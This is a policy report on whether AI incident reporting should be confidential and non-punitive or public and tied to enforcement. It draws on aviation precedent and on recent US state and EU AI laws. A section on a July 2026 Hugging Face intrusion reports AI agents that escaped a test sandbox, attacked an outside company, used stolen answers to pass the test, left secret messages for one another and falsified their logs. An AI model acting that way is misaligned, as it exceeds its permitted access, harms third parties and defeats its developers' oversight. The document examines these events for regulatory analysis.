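# Should AI incident reporting be blameless and confidential, or public and enforcement-linked?

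## What are the two models, and how does aviation combine them?

AI incident reporting means telling a regulator, or another body outside the company, that an AI system has caused harm. Such an event is called an incident, and one that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss. Several governments now require companies to report some of these events, but people disagree about what should happen to the reports. One camp favours the model that aviation made famous, in which the recipient keeps reports confidential and nobody is punished for an honest mistake. It argues that people who fear punishment keep quiet. The other camp wants regulators to publish reports and act on them, and wants injured people to be able to use them in court. It argues that a company has little reason to change if it can admit mistakes in private without penalty.

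The dispute involves four separate choices, and a reporting system can mix them fairly freely.

Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. A mandatory system penalises people who fail to report, while a voluntary one has to give them a reason to report. An anonymous report does not name its sender. With a confidential report, the recipient knows or can learn who sent it but does not reveal that person's identity. The recipient can then remove names and other identifying details to produce a de-identified report, which is fit to publish. Under non-punitive reporting, people are not penalised for honest mistakes, within stated limits. A safe harbor is a legal promise not to penalise or sue someone who meets set conditions.

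The remaining choice, which slogans about blame tend to omit, is whether incident reports can be used in lawsuits. Even if a regulator decides not to punish a company, people the company injured may still sue. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other at a stage called discovery. A plaintiff's lawyers may therefore obtain an incident report unless it is covered by a privilege, a legal rule that keeps a document or communication out of court proceedings.

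### How a report moves through ASRS

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the standard example of the confidential model, grew out of a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

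The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It then arranged for NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, explains that people would report more to a third party than to the regulator.

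Anyone in aviation can file a report with NASA. The form has a strip at the top for the sender's name and contact details, and NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, the federal accident investigator) and the FAA, all with the names still attached. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles the rest. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group it with any other accounts of the same event and may telephone the sender to clarify details. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the sender without keeping a copy. Staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroy the original report.

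Only some reports then enter the public database. Analysts pick those that deserve full analysis, and NASA keeps only a broad category for the rest. When a report points to something fixable, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing chart, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has authority over it. NASA has sent more than 8,150 of these alerts but cannot order anyone to act on them. Linda Connell of NASA defends this weakness in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, arguing that even a subtle appearance of bias would make people less willing to report.

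The reporter gets two protections. The first is that the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second is a penalty waiver, which matters because the FAA often learns of a violation some other way and can then act on it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, if it has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and if the pilot can prove, with the stamped strip, that he or she filed with NASA within 10 days of the violation or of when he or she should have noticed it. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. Because the finding of violation can stand, a pilot who has used the waiver once may have to wait five years to use it again.

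Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes an ordinary case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Flying in California, Accascina briefly clipped a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared", so Accascina mistook an instruction to stay out for permission to enter. No accident resulted, so a crash investigator would never have heard of it. Accascina reported it because NASA would protect the sender's identity and prompt filing brought limited immunity. The FAA agreed not to punish one small violation, and in return the report provided a useful lesson about ambiguous wording on a crowded frequency.

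### Just culture is not an amnesty

Such bargains follow a rule called just culture, which punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest errors. The cases in between are harder to judge. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, sorts unsafe acts into human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. Negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, while recklessness means noticing the risk and carrying on. Lawyers disagree about whether punishing negligence does any good. The working group quotes the argument in the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code that the threat of conviction gives people an extra motive to take care. It also cites the reply of the legal scholars Robinson and Grall that someone unaware of a danger arguably neither deserves blame nor can be deterred. The group adopts a version of just culture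 that agrees with Robinson and Grall and does not punish ordinary negligence. To settle a particular case, investigators can use a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with similar training, seeing events as they unfolded, would have behaved any differently. If the answer is probably no, blame serves no purpose.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, builds on this in two annexes to its founding convention, with accident investigation in Annex 13 and voluntary incident reporting in Annex 19. Trainees on ICAO's *Introduction to Just Culture* have to answer whether just culture is blame-free. Under the European Union's binding *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), it is not. The regulation protects front-line staff for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under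 Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, staff lose protection for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The article also requires each aviation organisation to consult its staff representatives and write its own just culture rules.

On the four choices, the EU system differs considerably from ASRS. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report significant risks within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. There is also a voluntary channel. Reports are confidential and may not be used to assign blame. However, the regulation's preamble leaves injured third parties free to bring civil claims under national law, and each member state decides whether to keep reports out of civil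 and criminal trials as well as disciplinary proceedings. A European controller who is protected from the employer and the regulator can therefore still be sued.

### Accidents get different treatment

Confidentiality does not extend to accidents. US operators must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and filing a report with NASA does not replace any report that other rules require. The NTSB investigates and publishes its conclusions, including the probable cause. Anyone who knowingly hides part of the wreckage faces up to ten years in prison.

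Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. The board's own regulation, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, limits this bar to the report containing the board's determinations, so the investigators' factual reports remain admissible. Plaintiffs can therefore use the findings about what broke and when, but must prove the cause themselves. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court in Washington state threw out both a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

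Aviation combines the confidential and public models. Small errors are reported through a protected channel, while accidents go to public investigators and the victims can sue. People who cite aviation for either side of the AI dispute usually mention only one part of this system.

### Does protection raise reporting?

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where the freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator in 1997 to reveal the contents of incident reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by its director of quality and analysis (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers were also failing to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. The head of their association described the problem on prime-time television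 in 2000. Parliament then took it up, and a new law came into force in August 2001.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the law fines people who fail to report, protects those who report within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, exempts reports from freedom of information requests, and penalizes officials who leak them. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, because if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays protected only by reporting it as well.

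In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 to 980. Advocates of confidential reporting often quote these figures, which are real but not comparable. GAIN Working Group E also records that reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, about a threefold increase. The 15 earlier reports were therefore apparently all losses of separation, and most of the 980 concerned lesser events that controllers had not been reporting before. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75 per cent for flight operations reports. The gains lasted, with Christensen counting an average of about 3,700 reports a year across Danish aviation up to early 2007.

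It is unclear what caused the threefold rise in reports, because the same law introduced both immunity and the duty to report. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of trust from that of the threat of a fine. Naviair, the air traffic service, also ran a briefing campaign for its controllers, set up a new investigation department and introduced electronic forms. No similar country without the reform served as a control. The number of reports also doesn't directly measure safety, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported before or after the reform. The regulator did use the reports to find a cluster of runway incursions by private pilots at one airport with an awkward layout. After a campaign, recorded incursions by private aircraft fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. This is encouraging, but the chart doesn't rule out the possibility that pilots had grown tired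 of reporting.

Something like the reverse of the Danish experiment happened in the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Reports of occurrences that controllers had caused fell from 45 in 2000 to 36 in 2001 and 26 in 2002, according to the *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services. The only incidents staff still reported were "comfortable" ones. Flight International warned at the time that prosecutions were scaring controllers into silence. The Dutch case is in one respect better evidence than the Danish one, because there was no new duty to report that could also have affected the numbers. But the numbers are small, and they were back at 45 in 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect reporters. Talks with prosecutors and politicians may have helped, or memories of the prosecution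 may have faded.

Together, the episodes make it likely that fear suppresses reports and that credible protection brings some of them back, but no one can tell from these data how large the effect is. ASRS has grown from about 400 reports a month early on to more than 10,000, but the FAA warns users of the database against reading trends into it. Nobody verifies most of the reports, many events never reach NASA, and some reporters may write to minimise their own fault. By contrast, *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), treats a rising total, which passed 350,000 in 2024, as a sign of a healthy safety culture. Both positions are reasonable, but neither lets a regulator conclude from the number of reports that flying has become safer or more dangerous.

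### Where the analogy with AI gives way

ASRS protects individual workers. A pilot who files a report could lose their licence, and the waiver covers their fine or suspension. Most proposals for confidential AI reporting, including the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry plan modelled on ASRS, would protect companies. A company has lawyers, shareholders and a commercial interest in how an incident is described. In the presentation *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, ASRS director Hooey (2021) states that the system is for neither whistleblowing nor accountability. That limit is sensible for a scheme about tired pilots and confusing signs, but less obviously so for one about corporate decisions.

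Aviation has an arrangement for companies that is very different from ASRS. Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, described in FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), an airline can avoid legal enforcement for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA immediately, before the agency finds out by other means, and stops the violation at once. It must also produce a comprehensive fix that the FAA accepts, with a follow-up audit. The FAA keeps qualifying disclosures from the public, but it knows which company made them, helps look for the root cause, and later checks the fix. Federal law requires US railroads to report accidents, but a provision headed *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* keeps those reports out of damages suits. Both arrangements are closer precedents for AI companies than the ASRS form that pilots file.

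AI incident reports would also be harder to de-identify. NASA received 106,087 aviation reports in 2023, so an account of a misheard clearance could have come from almost anyone. But only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A detailed account of how a new model failed might identify its developer even if the names were carefully removed.

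The most awkward difference between aviation and AI is visibility. In August 2026 Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's essay, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on volunteered evidence has no such leverage. The waiver depends largely on this visibility. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has probably left a radar track, so filing with NASA is an easy precaution in case the FAA sends a letter. A developer whose model misbehaves on its own servers may hold the only record. If nobody else can find out, the developer can avoid penalties by staying silent, so a promise of immunity gives it little reason to report.

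Outsiders sometimes notice incidents. Flores mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. But that happened because the problem reached computers outside OpenAI. Accascina conceded the objection was a good one, but answered that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all."

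## What do current AI laws do with an incident report?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier developers to report the most serious events to the state, and the EU's AI Act (2024) imposes broader reporting duties. All four laws keep the reports from the public, as the aviation model does, but none includes that model's waiver, so a company that files a report gets no immunity.

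| | Is reporting mandatory? | Who can read the report? | Can authorities use it against the sender? | Can a plaintiff use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, within 15 days | Emergency office and other parts of government | Nothing in the reporting section forbids it | The reporting section creates no privilege |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, within 72 hours | Financial services department and other parts of government | Nothing in the reporting section forbids it | The reporting section creates no privilege |
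| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, within 72 hours | Emergency agency, attorney general and other parts of government | Nothing in the Act forbids it | The Act creates no privilege |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, within 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities and the European Commission | Yes | Depends on national law |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Yes, though reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing | Depends on national law |

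### What the three states ask for

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act (General Business Law, Article 44-B) and the Illinois law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as largely modelled on the other two, but with annual independent audits added.

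The laws apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they define a critical safety incident in the same way. One of the four kinds of incident is when someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and a person is injured or killed as a result. Another is loss of control of a model that results in injury or death. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the laws use only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

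Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 originally covered more incidents, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to events "that actually result in harm". The three laws therefore cover almost no near misses, the main kind of report ASRS collects.

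The reports are also short. Under the reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES, which runs the portal, must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public.

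California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that spends a week working out what its model did could therefore be on time in California and late in the other two states. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

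Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems that never become critical safety incidents, but their value depends on how thoroughly the company looks for them.

### Can the attorney general use a report against its sender?

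California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one by asking the agency. Instead, the agencies will produce annual summaries that omit company names, trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. California's summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

An incident report can also reach the state's attorney general. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer sends its report to both the attorney general and the state emergency agency. The attorney general must review it and is the only official who can sue for the Act's main penalties. In New York, the report goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which "shall consider" forwarding it to the attorney general, according to the New York State Senate's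 *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). California's developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the statute lets either that office or the attorney general pass reports on, which implies that the attorney general may hold them too.

None of the three reporting sections contains anything like the FAA's promise not to use a report submitted to NASA in an enforcement action. An attorney general who receives a report appears free to build a case on it.

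Having a critical safety incident is not in itself a violation. The penalties apply to a large frontier developer that fails to report, omits a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. A candid report could expose a developer to a penalty for breaking its framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages risks and responds to incidents, and an honest account of a failure may show that the developer didn't do what it had promised. A cautious lawyer would therefore include little detail in the report's "short and plain statement" of the incident.

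The penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois sets the same limits. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Companies probably worry more about publicity and private lawsuits. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty for not reporting applies only to large ones.

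An exemption from a public records law limits what the agency gives to people who request records. It does not make the report privileged, and nothing in the reporting sections stops an injured person from demanding the developer's own copy in discovery. The New York and Illinois Acts expressly create no private right to sue for a breach, but both preserve other legal rights and remedies, so a plaintiff could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

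Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who reveal a violation or a serious danger to the public, and SB 53 also extended whistleblower protections. These protections shield employees from their employer, but they give the employer no reason to be candid with the state.

### Europe's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act uses the term "serious incident", and its definition is much wider than the American one. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could qualify without physically hurting anyone.

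The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The harm may be indirect, and the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to make a harmful decision.

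These deadlines will not matter in practice until the duties for high-risk systems take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Article 73 ties reporting closely to enforcement. Within seven days of receiving a report, the authority must take appropriate measures under EU product safety law, which can include having the product withdrawn. Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential, but one of its stated purposes is to protect inspections and investigations, so it probably doesn't bar them from using a report to start one. A company that reports its own infringement gets one modest advantage, because authorities must take this into account when setting a fine. Injured people may also seek evidence under the EU's new product liability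 rules.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models fall under Article 55 instead, which has required them since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every 4 weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

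The signatories recognise in the code's preamble that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the preamble does not create a safe harbor, so the AI Office can still investigate the facts in the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the early signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still binds it.

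### The voluntary federal channel

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA offered voluntary practices instead. These cover near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. A White House task force also plans a reporting process.

State law could still give the federal practices some force. Each of the three state laws lets a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. A guidance document can qualify as such a standard. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the standard violates state law. New York would also require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

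### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first serious test of these laws was the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and attacked a real company, apparently without anyone telling them to.

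California learned of the hack without a mandatory report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the news site that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

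The legal scholars Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already tested the event against the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three categories that require harm did not apply. The remaining category was deception, which they divided into three elements.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might equally have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. The second element was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting, not to provoke deception or an attack on another company. The third element, a materially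 increased catastrophic risk, looked hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties. They concluded that the law's application was unclear and that OpenAI was arguably not required to report.

Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in late August, more than two weeks after California announced its view. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as merely solving the task. The finding doesn't settle the third element. The laws list both an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, but reasonable people could disagree about whether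 this intrusion made a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on such judgements. A developer often can't tell whether its model was deceptive, or what the event implies about future risk, until someone has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation. The form would have revealed little anyway, because it has no questions about how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, how quickly it warned Hugging Face or whether there had been earlier signs.

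The European categories fit the event better, since the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is hurt. EU authorities received notice of the intrusion, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, after both disclosures.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure did not protect it in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report, SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek a penalty from a large developer that has broken its own safety framework. Supporters of non-punitive reporting warn about this outcome. Arnold and Llerena, who want more mandatory reporting, share part of this concern. They note that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

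Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine, which an aircraft operator could not do after an accident. OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question. The public therefore learned very little about the company's conduct, though it learned a good deal about the agents.

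Voluntary disclosure did not reveal everything either. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, but OpenAI's link to an earlier incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, came out through Reuters. SB 53 also covered none of these events.

### Attempts to close the gap

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a legal duty to disclose such hacks. OpenAI followed on August 21, becoming the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some near misses.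 But the proposal is narrow. It closely follows what had just happened at Hugging Face, and would not cover a model that deceived its developer without threatening an outsider's data.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and backed SB 53 only after he signed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion.

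The August request came in the last days of the legislative session. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed two bills on independent verification and AI auditors. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, still urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

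The state's own recommendations followed on November 18. They call for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Enacting these proposals will fall to Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws also take effect in January. They use the same definition of a critical safety incident that California found did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

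## Who should have to report, and who should see the reports?

California, New York and Illinois require only a few frontier developers to report incidents, limit the duty almost entirely to catastrophes, and keep the reports inside government. Some critics want more organisations to report, and to report less severe events. Others want the public to be able to file reports, or to read them. The leading AI companies, through their industry body, favour a narrow duty and would rather share everything else voluntarily.

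### What voluntary reporting misses

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary systems collect too few reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two systems that covered New York's hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the voluntary system of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state's hospitals. Some of this sixtyfold gap probably exists because the Joint Commission asks only about events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

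After analysing its data on operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, New York introduced new protocols in 2001. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but numbers this small are weak evidence of a benefit.

Dixon and Frase also cite the US road safety regulator, which in 2021 ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. Between 2016 and 2021, it had investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After the order, it recorded 522 crashes in under two years. The first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, so comparing them doesn't measure the order's effect. But the regulator probably wouldn't have heard of most of those 522 crashes without the order.

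Mandatory reporting also misses some incidents, because a legal definition written in advance will not cover kinds of failure that nobody foresaw. Dixon and Frase therefore propose a hybrid scheme. Companies would have to report defined incidents, anyone working with AI could voluntarily report events outside the definition, and a citizen channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. One national authority would set minimum requirements for all the channels, to avoid a problem seen in American hospital reporting. More than half the states base their mandatory hospital reporting on the same list of serious events, but they have adapted it in different ways, which makes national trends hard to see.

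In a follow-up publication, CSET proposed a report template covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. California's form covers much less.

Under the hybrid scheme, a company that failed to report through the mandatory channel could face legal consequences. Dixon and Frase would adapt the standard form to privacy rules in different sectors, and they acknowledge that automatically recording a system's activity could expose proprietary data. The scheme relies partly on voluntary reports, so it is a serious omission that they neither propose immunity for companies that report candidly nor discuss whether a plaintiff could use a report in court.

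### Reports from beyond the developer

The state laws rely on the company that trained a model to know when it causes harm. The company often won't know if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that open-weight models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The model's developer would not see such an attack. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should extend to the whole supply chain, including businesses that deploy AI. They also object to basing the duty to report on the computing power used in training, because it indicates little about how much autonomy an AI agent has or what tools it can use. They think the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting,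 and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome.

Ordinary users also learn of problems, but they seldom tell the government. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had had a problem with a product. Of these, 81 per cent had told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, a public portal like California's will miss most of the problems they know about unless companies must also collect complaints and pass on the serious ones.

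Governments use AI too. In *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, Shaffer Shane warned that the UK's plans for regulating AI had no effective system for reporting incidents. Regulators would collect some reports from their own sectors, but could miss failures of general-purpose models, harmful advice from AI companions and errors in public services. Shaffer Shane recommended that the responsible department first create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits, and possibly share those reports with the public. The department should then ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are, and build up its own staff to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. One advantage of starting with the government's own systems is that ministers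 can order their departments to report without passing a law or negotiating with companies.

### Should the recipient be a regulator?

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compare systems along seven dimensions:

- the goal, which may be learning or holding companies accountable
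- who sends and who receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how far a danger must develop before someone reports it, from a latent hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

The goal of a reporting system largely determines who should report and who should see the reports. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems because they can penalise a company that reports a violation or fails to report. Agencies without that power usually run non-punitive systems, and people trust them more because they can't impose penalties. Wei and Heim also argue against relying on regulators because an agency may avoid asking for reports that would make its own supervision look poor.

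They found few systems that pursue both goals, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build two, as US aviation did. But copying NASA's role does not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details of their models. Labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

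Some evidence suggests that sending reports to an enforcer changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft were 10.1 per cent lower on average under these laws, possibly because companies took more care. Kesari also found that companies had used an exemption for encrypted data to avoid reporting breaches in which the thief took the encryption key too. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. These findings concern consumer complaints, and AI incidents may not respond in the same way, but the results suggest that accountability can prevent harm.

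### Where near misses should go

Near misses are the hardest events to fit into this arrangement. They are valuable because they are common, although estimates of their frequency vary widely. A 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, cited by Wei and Heim, found that 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, or between four and five harmless events for each harmful one. A 2001 review by Shojania and colleagues put the ratio as high as 300 to one. The difference probably depends on what staff bother to record. Near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim report a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

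The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would also keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that legal duties apply only to precisely defined events, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and that the companies with those duties help define the events. It warns that a broad duty would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. Deadlines, it says, should leave time for proper analysis. Sharing information voluntarily should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies that fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors will share less.

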